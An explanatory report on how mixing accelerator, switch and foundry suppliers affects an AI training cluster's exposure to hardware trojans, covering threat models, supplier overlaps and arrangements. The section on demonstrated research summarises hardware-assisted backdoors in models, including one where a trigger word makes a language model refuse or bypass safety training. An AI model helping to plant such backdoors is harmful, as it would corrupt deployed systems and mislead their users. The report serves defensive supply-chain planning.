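# Mixing accelerator, switch and foundry suppliers within one AI training cluster

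## The parts of a training cluster and the threat from a compromised foundry

A training cluster is a large group of computers that work together to train one AI model. Most of its arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are chips built for the matrix calculations used in AI. Examples include Nvidia's and AMD's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Other chips move data between the accelerators. Very few companies design these chips for the largest clusters, and even fewer can manufacture them. A foundry is a company that manufactures chips, usually to other companies' designs.

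Operators usually fill a cluster with one model of accelerator because identical chips are easier to program and synchronize. But if the foundry that made that accelerator had hidden a malicious circuit in it, every accelerator in the cluster would contain the circuit. Mixing suppliers means building the cluster from chips by several designers and foundries, so that a compromised foundry can alter only some of them. A mixed cluster is one in which chips from two or more suppliers work on the same training run. How much mixing helps depends on what the malicious circuit does and how much the unaltered chips rely on results from the altered ones.

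Government guidance has begun to mention the danger. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo and Tomlinson (2026) list backdoors in accelerators and networking gear among the threats to AI data centers. They call the hardware supply chain concentrated and poorly secured, and blame the rush to meet demand.

### One training step

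Training repeats one cycle, called a step, a very large number of times. Each accelerator starts a step with some or all of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in fast memory inside its package. It receives a batch of training examples and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, until the model produces a prediction. A number called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was. The accelerator then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight were moved slightly on its own. Finally, the accelerators pool their gradients and move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

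No single chip could do this for a large model in a reasonable time, so the chips exchange data throughout the step. The scale-up network, which carries the heaviest traffic, consists of very fast links between the accelerators in one server or rack. Guo and Tomlinson give Nvidia's NVLink as an example. The scale-out network, typically InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins the racks into one cluster. A network card (NIC) connects each server or accelerator to the scale-out network. Switches pass the traffic along, each using a switch chip to forward data from one port to another.

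The network cards use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which saves time by letting a card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. As a result, the card has access to memory by design, and weights and gradients pass through it in readable form unless the operator encrypts them first.

When many accelerators combine or share data at once, engineers speak of a collective operation. The most important one in training is the all-reduce, in which every chip contributes a number and every chip receives the total. Suppose four chips have computed gradients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 for the same weight. After the all-reduce each of them has the sum, 1.2, and divides by four to get 0.3. In its simplest form, the update for a weight *w* with *N* chips is

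w ← w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

where *gᵢ* is the gradient from chip *i* and *η* is a small step size. Every chip applies the same average, so all copies of the weight stay equal. The same arithmetic spreads errors. If the last chip reported 5.0 instead of 0.5, the average would come out at 1.425, and the three sound chips would apply it along with the faulty one.

### Data, tensor and pipeline parallelism

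The three basic ways to divide a training run among chips differ in which weights each chip holds. For example, four accelerators might train a toy model of four layers, each with one matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, or four million in total.

Data parallelism divides the training examples among the chips. Each chip holds all four million weights and processes a quarter of the batch, and an all-reduce then combines the four sets of gradients. A common variant saves memory by storing only a quarter of the weights on each chip and fetching the others shortly before use, but the whole model still passes through every chip during each step.

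Tensor parallelism divides each matrix among the chips. Each chip holds 250 of the 1,000 columns in all four layers, or one million weights. For a layer with input X and matrix W, the chips split W into W₁, W₂, W₃ and W₄, and chip *i* computes only XWᵢ. No chip can finish a layer alone, so the four must exchange partial results at every layer. Engineers therefore tend to keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up network.

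Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth. Each chip holds one complete layer, again one million weights, and sends its output to the chip with the next layer. In a real model, a chip or group of chips would hold several consecutive layers. The chips exchange less data than under tensor parallelism, but a chip that fails or slows down delays the others.

Large runs combine all three. A cluster might split each matrix across 8 accelerators, divide the layers into 16 groups, and run 64 copies of this arrangement on different examples. That takes 8 × 16 × 64 = 8,192 accelerators. Each holds 1/128 of the weights, the same portion as 63 others.

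### Who makes a chip, and where a trojan can enter

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) explains that most companies that design chips no longer own an advanced factory. The designer creates a layout, a file that fixes the shape and position of every transistor and wire, and sends it to a foundry. The foundry turns the layout into masks and prints their patterns onto silicon wafers. The foundry or a separate packaging company then cuts up the wafers and mounts each chip in a package, which for an accelerator also holds its memory. Competing designers often use the same foundry, so chips from different brands may be made in the same factory.

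A hardware trojan is a malicious circuit added to a chip somewhere along this path. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) divides it into a trigger, which sets the trojan off, and a payload, which is the harm it does. Until the trigger fires, the chip usually works normally.

Areno (2020), in *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits*, a white paper for Intel, finds openings for attack in all seven stages of a chip's path from first concept to delivery. During design, an employee, a tampered design tool or a circuit block bought from another company can introduce a trojan. During fabrication, someone at the foundry can alter the layout by adding, removing or replacing components. During testing, a tester can falsify the results to hide an earlier change.

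In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) took the role of a rogue foundry employee and added trojans to the finished layouts of four encryption circuits. They found that the whole insertion could take little more than an hour. Many other studies stop at simulation, but they had the chip manufactured, and the trojans leaked the secret key in every sample they tested. The chip used 65-nanometer technology, which is many generations behind a current accelerator, and an encryption circuit is tiny compared with an accelerator.

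### The threat model

Mixing suppliers responds to one version of the threat, in which the designer is honest but one foundry alters every copy of a chip it makes. The buyer's tests miss the change, and a trigger activates it later, when the chips are running in a cluster.

The assumption about tests is easy to defend. Functional testing feeds inputs to a chip and checks the outputs, and Areno points out that trying every possible input is infeasible for most components. If a trigger responds to a single 64-bit value, running through all the values at a billion tries a second would take more than 580 years. Software that searches circuit designs for suspicious structures can also miss trojans. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) hid trojan-like patterns in designs far larger than the usual public test cases, and leading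 machine-learning detectors failed to find them. Such software also examines only the design, and a foundry makes its changes after the design is finished.

The remaining check is physical inspection, in which a laboratory grinds a chip down and compares electron-microscope images of it with the layout. Dorschel and colleagues looked for the limits of this method in images of four chips, made in processes from 90 down to 28 nanometers. In all four they found pairs of standard building blocks that perform different functions but look alike in the images, such as one that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. By swapping such blocks, they designed a backdoor for a small processor that would not be visible in the images. The smallest process had the most look-alikes, which suggests the problem could be worse in accelerators, whose features are smaller still. The finding concerns only one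 kind of image, however, and more expensive microscopy may tell some of the blocks apart. Designers can also avoid the confusable blocks with little overhead. The study considered only attackers who swap blocks from the foundry's standard library, and its authors see no practical defense against a foundry free to change anything.

Comparing chips with each other does not reveal a change that all of them carry. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that every chip from an untrusted foundry is suspect, so the tester has no chip known to be clean.

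The same paper notes that a foundry might alter only part of a batch, so the assumption that it alters every copy may not hold. Detailed inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips is bad and the buyer inspects *n* of them, the chance of picking only good ones is (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1 percent of the chips are bad and the buyer inspects 50, that chance is about 60 percent, even if the inspection is perfectly accurate. A cautious attacker might therefore prefer to alter only some of the chips. Altering every copy is still the worst case for a uniform cluster, and the case in which a second supplier helps most.

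The model also assumes the foundry acts alone. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) proposes a way to measure how much the threat increases when attackers at several stages of the supply chain cooperate, as a foundry and a testing company might.

### Stopping, leaking and corrupting

A payload can stop the chip, leak data or corrupt results, and the three make very different demands on the attacker.

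A trojan that only stops the chip has the fewest requirements. It needs no information about the model and no outside connection, and a count of operations or a date could trigger it. Stopping a single chip would have little lasting effect, however. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. One failed node can halt a training run that has been going for weeks, but operators save checkpoints, copies of the run's state from which they can resume, and route work around broken machines. To cause a lasting halt, a trojan would have to disable more chips than the operator can replace, or disable them again after each restart, which a foundry could arrange if it had altered every copy of the chip.

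A compromised chip can leak data only if it holds something worth taking and can get it to an attacker. How much of the model a chip holds depends on its place in the run. It holds the entire model under plain data parallelism, but only 1/128 of it in the larger example above. Getting the data to an attacker is the harder part. The trojans in Perez and Pagliarini's chips signalled the key through small changes in power consumption. According to TalTech, the Estonian university where the two worked, the researchers read the signal with an oscilloscope. Inside a guarded data center, an attacker would need equipment or an accomplice close to the chip to read such a signal. Otherwise the data has to leave over the network, through cards, switches and gateways that the accelerator's foundry may have had no part in making.

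The amount of data an attacker needs to steal also matters. A model of one trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Sending it over a hidden channel of one megabit per second would take about six months, whereas a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a millisecond. Guo and Tomlinson mention that high-security data centers can cap the rate of traffic at their gateways. Such a cap protects weights much more than it protects keys.

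Corruption covers two aims that differ greatly in difficulty. An attacker who only wants to spoil a run has to make the chips compute wrongly, which some already do by accident. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip passes its factory tests and later returns wrong results without an error message. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) proposes a way to cause similar faults on purpose. A malicious foundry or circuit vendor would tamper with the arithmetic units so that they pass the tests after manufacture but age too fast and begin to make errors in use. Accidental faults would give such sabotage some cover, but they have also given operators a reason to check their chips, and large errors would tend to show up in the loss.

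Planting a chosen behavior in a model is much harder. The trojan has to change the right numbers at the right moment, but the matrices an accelerator receives aren't labeled by model or layer. The foundry also finished the chip before the model existed.

### What researchers have demonstrated

In *Evil from Within*, a 2024 paper from the ACSAC security conference, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues got around that last obstacle with a trojan that can take instructions after the chip is in use. They added it to a commercial accelerator design running on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, and targeted a model that recognizes traffic signs. On most images the model worked as before, but when a stop sign carried a certain visual pattern, the system read it as a right-of-way sign. The trojan did this by replacing 30 of the model's weights inside the accelerator, so an inspection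 of the model's files would not have revealed the change. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24 percent and did not slow it down.

The attacker in this scenario needs access to the chip before or during manufacture, and later to the deployed device to copy the model and program the trojan. Warnecke and colleagues consider this realistic for states and large corporations. The later access is easier to get to a car in a repair shop than to a frontier laboratory's cluster.

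Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, split the attack between model and chip. A supplier slightly alters an image classifier so that a trigger in the picture produces an internal signal, and a small circuit in the accelerator responds to the signal by forcing the wrong answer. On its own, the altered model classified triggered images correctly, and tools that scan models for backdoors found nothing. With the altered hardware, the simplest version of the attack succeeded every time on four standard image datasets. The circuit added at most about 0.1 percent to the area, a figure that comes from design tools set to a 45-nanometer process, as Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports. The researchers argue that hardware tests would miss such a small addition, but they did not run those tests. The study covers custom chips for small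 devices and excludes commercial GPUs.

In November 2026, *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models. The experiments mainly used models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, but the paper showed that the method also applies to one with 70 billion. On two of the smaller models, a trigger word in the prompt caused a refusal more than 99 percent of the time with the altered hardware and less than 10 percent of the time without it. An attack meant to get past safety training succeeded in about 82 percent of cases. The trigger could also be a word the model wrote in its answer, so screening prompts would not have caught it. The researchers implemented the hardware part on an FPGA, and the malicious supplier again had both the model's weights and the chip design.

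All three attacks act on a finished model that is answering queries. During training the weights change at every step, so a trojan that looks for particular weights would soon stop finding them. The two split attacks also rely on a supplier who edits the model before deployment, and a foundry selling chips to an AI company has no opportunity to do that. The demonstrations make it credible that a very small circuit can steer a known model, but they fall far short of showing that a foundry could plant a chosen behavior in a frontier model during training. Stopping the chips or making them compute badly would be much easier.

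### Has it ever happened?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a trojan inserted by a foundry. Schneier on Security's *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level* (2018) quotes a research paper as saying that no hardware trojans had been reported in practice. The HAMLOCK paper of 2025 cites documented backdoors in a military-grade FPGA and in secure-boot components, but a chip's designer could equally have inserted a backdoor, and neither case is known to be a foundry's work. The paper acknowledges that no incidents have been widely observed in accelerators.

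The best-known public allegation, reported by Bloomberg in October 2018, is that Chinese spies had a tiny extra chip built into Supermicro server motherboards. That tampering would have happened during circuit board assembly, so this case does not concern a foundry either. The customers named in the story firmly denied it, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*. New Electronics' *Trust no-one* adds that security agencies on both sides of the Atlantic said they could find no evidence for it.

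It is hard to say how reassuring the lack of recorded cases should be. A trojan that escapes testing would also go unrecorded, and a government that discovered one might keep quiet. But a foundry depends on its customers' trust and would risk its whole business by inserting one. The threat seems worth planning for more because of the damage it could do than because of any sign that it is under way.

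In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged backdoor in the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, the agency cited unnamed American experts and claimed that someone could disable the chip remotely and track its location. It published no evidence. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the company's chips contain anything of the kind and called built-in kill switches a gift to hackers. The agency accused Nvidia, the chip's designer, and not the foundry that manufactured it. A backdoor in the design would be present whichever foundry made the H20, so a buyer who believed the accusation would need a second designer rather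 than a second foundry.

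## Which suppliers are independent of one another

A second supplier protects a cluster only against attackers who cannot compromise both suppliers. For this purpose, two parts are independent if no single compromised organization or tool could alter both. This test applies to everyone who works on a chip, from the first circuit description to the finished package, not just the company whose name is on it.

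Let S(A) be the set of all organizations and tools able to change chip A. Chips A and B are independent if S(A) and S(B) have no member in common. Suppose that

S(A) = {designer 1, foundry 1, memory maker 1, design software 1}

S(B) = {designer 2, foundry 1, memory maker 2, design software 1}

These chips have different designers and different memory, but foundry 1 or the vendor of the design software could alter both. The foundry and the vendor are each a common cause, a shared dependency that can compromise both chips together. How much damage either does depends on how the operator arranges the chips.

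Almost no two advanced chips fully pass this test. A buyer therefore has to decide which attackers to plan for and look for overlaps that those attackers could exploit.

### Brand, design, foundry, packaging and country

Suppliers with different brands may not be independent. Dell and Supermicro both sell servers built around the same Nvidia accelerators, so a trojan in the accelerator would be in both companies' servers. Two brands can also share a design company. Broadcom sells its own switch chips and network cards, and is Google's long-standing partner in developing the TPU, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how the research institute tracks the supply of AI chips. If an operator linked TPUs with Broadcom switches, an attacker at Broadcom might be able to compromise both.

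One brand can also fill every position in the cluster. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 lists processors, accelerators, NVLink switches, network adapters, and switch chips for both InfiniBand and Ethernet among the company's products.

Using a different chip design keeps out an attacker who works at one design company, who may be more dangerous than an attacker at the manufacturer. NIST's paper on collusion rates the threat of a trojan at 10 when all the relevant insiders cooperate, 8 without the manufacturer, and 6 without the designer. Designers know the inside of the chip and can choose a trigger that testers will almost never hit, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where it is easier to find. The ratings only rank the combinations and are based on the authors' judgment, not on measurement.

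Chips made at a different foundry are out of reach of an attacker at the first foundry company. Using a different packaging house matters because the packager joins the processor to its memory and could tamper with the connection. Manufacturing in a different country matters mainly when the attacker is a government, which can give orders to every factory on its territory and so might be able to compel two foundries there even if they are separate companies.

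### Who makes the main parts

Modern accelerators contain several pieces of silicon, called dies. One or more logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the model's weights and supply them to the logic dies at high speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading American designers. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the logic dies for all four and joins them to the memory, using a packaging technology called CoWoS. Three companies make the memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

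Foundries name their manufacturing processes after a nominal size in nanometers, and newer generations have smaller numbers. TSMC's N3 and N2 are its 3- and 2-nanometer families. The process details for accelerators come from Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* and The Decoder.

| Part | Designer | Foundry | Packaging | Memory in the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators: Blackwell, Rubin | Nvidia | TSMC (4NP, 3NP) | TSMC | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron |
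| Accelerators: MI350X, MI400 | AMD | TSMC (N3; N3 and N2) | TSMC | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron |
| Accelerators: TPU v6, v7, v8 | Google, with Broadcom | TSMC (5 nm, then N3) | TSMC | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron |
| Accelerators: Trainium2, Trainium3 | Amazon, with partners such as Marvell and Alchip | TSMC (5 nm, then N3) | TSMC | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron |
| Accelerators: Ascend | Huawei | SMIC, per trade reports | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
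| Switch chips: NVLink Switch, Quantum, Spectrum | Nvidia | TSMC, per trade reports | Seldom disclosed | Usually none |
| Switch chips: Tomahawk, Jericho | Broadcom | TSMC, per trade reports | Seldom disclosed | None in Tomahawk, HBM in Jericho |
| Switch chips: Teralynx | Marvell | TSMC, per trade reports | Seldom disclosed | Usually none |
| Switch chips: Silicon One | Cisco | TSMC, per trade reports | Seldom disclosed | HBM in some models |
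| Network cards: ConnectX, BlueField | Nvidia | TSMC, per trade reports | Seldom disclosed | Usually none |
| Network cards: Thor | Broadcom | TSMC, per trade reports | Seldom disclosed | Usually none |
| Network cards: Pensando | AMD | TSMC, per trade reports | Seldom disclosed | Usually none |

The networking entries are less certain than the accelerator entries. Epoch AI's data excludes networking equipment, and companies that announce a new switch chip often give the process generation without naming the factory or the packager. The memory column is also incomplete, because a buyer can't tell from an accelerator's model name which of the three companies made its memory.

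### How many foundries a buyer can reach

For a developer outside China who wants established training accelerators in large numbers, the answer is one, TSMC.

Huawei is the exception among large suppliers because it developed its Ascend accelerators through a separate manufacturing chain after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Ascend accelerators made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. Few Western developers could use them, because the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that doing so could breach export controls. A Chinese operator could in principle draw on two foundries by combining Ascend and Nvidia accelerators, if the US and Chinese governments both allowed the Nvidia purchase. That permission is unreliable, as the dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip shows.

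TSMC had 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), while Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC had 5.4 percent. Those shares cover every kind of chip, including simple ones made on old equipment. For processes of 5 nanometers and below, which current accelerators need, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has between 85 and 95 percent of the world's capacity. That range is based on analysts' estimates because nobody publishes a full count.

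Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most went into phones, computers and other products. If TSMC has 90 percent of capacity, the other foundries' 10 percent could in theory have nearly covered the four designers' needs in those years. But Samsung and Intel use much of their capacity for their own chips, and demand from AI is rising fast. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis expects accelerators to take about 86 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity by 2027.

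### A cluster of Nvidia and AMD chips from TSMC

The easiest mixed cluster to buy today would combine Nvidia and AMD accelerators, for example half Rubin and half MI400. Two different companies design these chips, but the same foundry makes both.

This arrangement helps protect against an insider at either design company. An Nvidia engineer who hid a circuit in Rubin could not put it into AMD's chip, so half of the accelerators would be free of it. A malicious circuit block that only one of the two companies had bought from outside would also be limited to that company's half. If NIST is right to rank designers above manufacturers as potential attackers, the cluster is protected against the more capable of the two.

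How much a second chip design protects against an attack at the foundry depends on who the attacker is and how much of TSMC they control. A lone rogue employee, the role Perez and Pagliarini played, might have access to one customer's files and not the other's. Even with access to both, the employee would have to understand two unrelated layouts and build a trojan for each, which is harder but not impossible. In a roundtable from around 2019, published by Semiconductor Engineering, Warren Savage of the University of Maryland argued that a single person is the weakest point in a supply chain and can bring down the whole chain.

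An attacker higher up who controlled the steps that the two products share could tamper with both chips. TSMC gives its customers libraries of standard building blocks and uses its own software to turn their layouts into masks. A payload that only stops the chip could probably attach to features that most processors have, such as the clock signal. Stealing weights or changing particular results would take separate engineering for each design. A government that could compel TSMC's management would have the staff and time for that, so the second brand adds little protection against it.

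Differences in manufacturing process also make the chips slightly more independent. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia uses TSMC's 3-nanometer process for Rubin, while AMD uses the 2-nanometer process for the MI400's compute dies and the 3-nanometer process for some supporting dies. TSMC runs the two processes largely in different plants, so an attacker confined to a 3-nanometer plant could alter Rubin's logic but not the MI400's compute dies. The attacker could still alter the supporting dies, though, and data for the compute dies may pass through them.

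### Do Taiwan and Arizona count as two suppliers?

TSMC has so far concentrated its most advanced production in a few places. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) describes Fab 18, a complex in southern Taiwan, as the main base for the company's 3-nanometer process, which produced 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC is now spreading this production out. TrendForce reports that its second Arizona plant should begin 3-nanometer mass production in the second half of 2027, and its second plant in Japan in 2028. TSMC has committed a total of $265 billion to the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Semiconductors* page.

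A second site protects against an earthquake, a blockade or a corrupt technician in one plant. The technician could change only the wafers that passed through that plant, so a buyer who could trace each chip to its factory could limit such an attack by using chips from both sites in the cluster.

TSMC's plants in Arizona and Taiwan are not independent of each other if the attacker is inside the company's central functions. Both work from the same customer file and rely on the same process technology, building blocks and management. A trojan that enters the file before TSMC divides the work will end up in chips from both plants. The two supply streams can also merge again at packaging, if wafers from both plants go to the same packaging lines. Being in the United States might make it harder for a foreign government to interfere at the Arizona plant, but the parent company still controls it.

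The foundry's Arizona site gives a buyer some protection against events in Taiwan or a local insider, but much less if the buyer's concern is the foundry itself. The Arizona and Taiwan sites do not meet the definition of independent suppliers.

### What a change of foundry leaves in common

Suppose a buyer did find accelerators from two foundries. Their makers would still share several suppliers.

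Design software is the hardest shared dependency to avoid. Engineers describe a chip in code, and software turns the description into a network of logic gates and then into a layout with billions of transistors. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of these programs. No human could check the output transistor by transistor, so a tampered program could in theory add circuits to rival designers' chips. The attack would be difficult, because it would also have to evade the separate programs that designers run to confirm that the layout matches the original description, some of which may come from a different vendor.

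An attacker could more easily insert a trojan through a licensed circuit block. Designers rarely create a whole chip themselves, so they buy ready-made blocks for standard jobs such as connecting to memory or running high-speed network links. A trojan in a popular block would end up in every chip that uses the block, whichever foundry makes the chip. NIST lists three stages at which someone can insert a trojan, which are design, the combining of these blocks, and manufacturing. In the same roundtable, Savage worried about the growing number of blocks from all over the world, some from companies the buyer has never dealt with. Synopsys and Cadence are also leading sellers of such blocks, so one company may supply both a designer's software and part of its circuit.

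Every weight an accelerator uses passes through its high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make. Buyers have little room to choose among them. Epoch AI describes all three as effectively sold out and expects the shortage to last through 2027. Each memory stack rests on a base die, a layer of logic that manages its data traffic. TSMC makes SK Hynix's base dies for the newest generation, HBM4, so an accelerator made by Samsung or Intel could contain TSMC logic if it used SK Hynix memory. TrendForce notes that Samsung's foundry is taking more orders for base dies, so an accelerator made by TSMC could likewise contain Samsung logic.

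Advanced packaging is almost as concentrated as logic manufacturing. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes TSMC as essentially controlling CoWoS capacity. CoWoS places logic and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon filled with very fine wiring. All data moving between processor and memory crosses it. An ordinary interposer has no computing circuits, which limits what an attacker could do with it, but a packager could try to substitute one that does. If Samsung or Intel made a logic die and sent it to TSMC for packaging, TSMC would still have physical access to the finished product.

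Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small computer separate from the accelerator that lets staff restart the machine, monitor its temperature and update its software remotely. It works even when the main processor is off. The Taiwanese company ASPEED supplies most of the world's controllers, so Nvidia and AMD servers may well carry the same one. An attacker who controlled it could shut down both kinds of machine without compromising the accelerators. Reading the weights would be harder, because the controller normally has no direct path to the accelerator's memory.

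Using a second foundry still helps despite these shared suppliers, because a foundry sees the complete layout and prints every transistor, while most of the others handle one part of the chip or one step of the work. For a buyer worried mainly about the foundry, changing it removes the largest overlap. But two supply chains that look independent can still share a supplier of memory stacks or management chips, and an attacker will look for that shared supplier.

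### What Samsung and Intel can offer in 2026

Intel and Samsung are the only companies besides TSMC that can make leading-edge logic chips for customers outside China. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), both had 2-nanometer-class products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. Intel's was the Panther Lake laptop processor, and Samsung's was the Exynos 2600 phone processor. Being first to market is little evidence that a company can make large accelerators in volume. Yield, the share of chips that are usable, matters more because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

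Samsung still has a problem with yield. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* describes improving it as the main goal for the company's 2-nanometer process, while demand for the older 4- and 5-nanometer processes supports its revenue. Samsung's advantage is that it can make the logic and the memory and package them together. This could help security by making a Samsung accelerator almost independent of TSMC, but it could also hurt security because the accelerator would depend on Samsung for nearly everything.

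In November 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for the company's 18A process. Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, reports that Intel did not name the customer, which will use an improved version called 18A-P. In June, that version entered risk production, the stage at which a foundry makes small batches to prove that a process works. The Japanese designer Socionext had already said in August that it would develop chips on 18A-P, so the unnamed customer may not be the first. Neither deal is known to involve a training accelerator.

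Intel's packaging may become useful sooner than its foundry. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) also reports an expanded agreement with Microsoft's Azure cloud business that uses EMIB, Intel's technology for joining several dies in one package. EMIB lets designers avoid TSMC's CoWoS packaging even if TSMC still makes the logic dies.

Intel has limited capacity to serve as a second foundry. It canceled factories in three countries and then ran short of production space, according to *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). SemiAnalysis notes that TSMC makes some of Intel's PC processors, so an Intel chip does not necessarily come from a second foundry.

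### Moving a design to a second foundry

A chip layout made for TSMC will not work at Samsung or Intel. Each foundry has its own rules for how close wires may run, its own electrical behavior and its own library of building blocks. The designer can keep the code that describes what the chip should do, but engineers have to map it onto the new building blocks, lay it out again and adjust it until every signal arrives on time. They also need new versions of the licensed blocks, especially those for memory and fast links, which depend heavily on the manufacturing process. They then need new masks, test chips, a revised package and months of checks.

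Designers do not usually publish what it costs to port a design. Widely quoted industry estimates put a complete 5-nanometer design at around half a billion dollars, including software. A port should cost less because it reuses the code and most of the software, but it could still cost hundreds of millions at the newest processes. The largest designers can afford that. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, so half a billion dollars would be about 1 percent of their combined spending that year. A small company with one product would find the expense much harder to justify.

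Time is the greater obstacle. Porting a design to another foundry typically takes more than a year. An advanced wafer spends several months in the factory, and Epoch AI assumes about ten more weeks between a finished wafer and the sale of the accelerator. One faulty test version can therefore delay the port by around half a year. Nvidia releases a new platform roughly every year, with Blackwell Ultra in fiscal 2026 and Rubin due in the second half of fiscal 2027. If a company began the port after finishing the first version, the ported chip might reach customers only when the next generation was already on sale. To avoid that, the company would have to develop both versions side by side, with two engineering teams for much of the work, and reserve capacity at both foundries.

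Tesla said in 2025 that TSMC and Samsung would both make its AI5 processor, in slightly different versions because the two companies turn a design into silicon differently. The AI5 is mainly for cars and robots, so it does not give frontier developers a second source of training accelerators. But Tesla's plan suggests that a large buyer can split a design between foundries if it wants the extra supply badly enough.

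Security alone has rarely been a strong enough reason to make a chip at two foundries. Luis Ancajas of Micron argued in the Semiconductor Engineering roundtable that companies should avoid security features tied to one manufacturer, because these make production harder to move. A designer who planned for two foundries from the start could also choose circuit blocks available at both. A cluster that used both versions of the chip would be protected against one foundry but not against the designer, the reverse of a cluster that mixes Nvidia and AMD accelerators made by TSMC.

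## How the arrangement of suppliers decides what mixing protects

Using independent suppliers can make a cluster more secure or less secure, depending on how the operator combines their chips. With two suppliers, the operator can divide the work between them, force an attacker to get through equipment from both, or give both the same work and compare the answers. An arrangement that works well against a trojan designed to stop chips can make a leak more likely.

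### Side by side, in series or repeated

Suppliers are arranged side by side when each does part of the work. An operator might buy 4,000 accelerators from one supplier and 4,000 from another and use all of them for one training run. If a trojan stops one supplier's chips, the other 4,000 still work. But both halves handle the model's weights and contribute gradients, so an attacker who wants to steal the weights or corrupt the training needs to compromise only one supplier, and can pick the easier one.

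Two suppliers are in series when an attacker must compromise both to succeed. Suppose data can leave a building only through a gateway, and the gateway's chips come from a different foundry than the accelerators. A trojan in the accelerators might hide weights in the outgoing traffic, but an uncompromised gateway could still limit that traffic to a very low rate. If the trojan were in the gateway instead, it could let everything out, but the attacker would gain little if uncompromised accelerators sent the gateway only encrypted weights. The drawback is fragility, because traffic depends on both devices and either one can cut it off.

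An operator can run the same calculation on chips from different suppliers and compare the results. If one supplier's chips return a wrong number, comparing two suppliers reveals the error but not which supplier is at fault. With three, the operator can accept the result that two of them agree on. Repeating the work makes leaks easier, because every supplier's chips receive the same data. It also needs two or three times as much hardware, unless the operator repeats only a sample of the work.

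One cluster can contain all of these arrangements. Accelerators from two suppliers might share the training run in parallel, a gateway from a third might sit in series with them, and a few spare machines might repeat randomly chosen steps. Protection therefore depends less on the number of suppliers than on which of them an attacker would have to compromise to deliver a given payload.

### An illustrative calculation

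A hypothetical example shows how much the arrangement matters. Suppose each supplier has a 2 percent chance of carrying a trojan that an attacker can use, and a trojan at one supplier doesn't change the odds at the others. The 2 percent is only illustrative, since nobody knows the real probability.

A cluster with a single supplier then has a 2 percent chance of containing a trojan that can leak data. If three suppliers each provide a third of the accelerators, all three have to be clean for the cluster to be safe. The chance that at least one is not clean is

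1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059

or 5.9 percent. Mixing has almost tripled the chance of a leak. The same figure applies to corruption if nobody checks the results.

For a payload that stops the chips, mixing leaves the expected loss unchanged. With one supplier, there is a 2 percent chance of losing the whole cluster. With three, each has a 2 percent chance of taking down a third of it, so the expected loss is still 3 × 0.02 × ⅓ = 0.02 of the cluster. But the chance of losing the whole cluster falls from 2 percent to 0.02³, or 8 in a million, while the chance of losing at least a third of it rises to 5.9 percent. Mixing therefore helps a developer who could carry on with two thirds of the chips a great deal, but may hurt one who needs every chip to meet a deadline.

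With two suppliers in series, an attacker gets through only if both carry a usable trojan. The probability is 0.02², or 0.04 percent, one fiftieth of the 2 percent risk with a single supplier. But service now depends on both suppliers, and the chance that at least one can interrupt it is about 4 percent.

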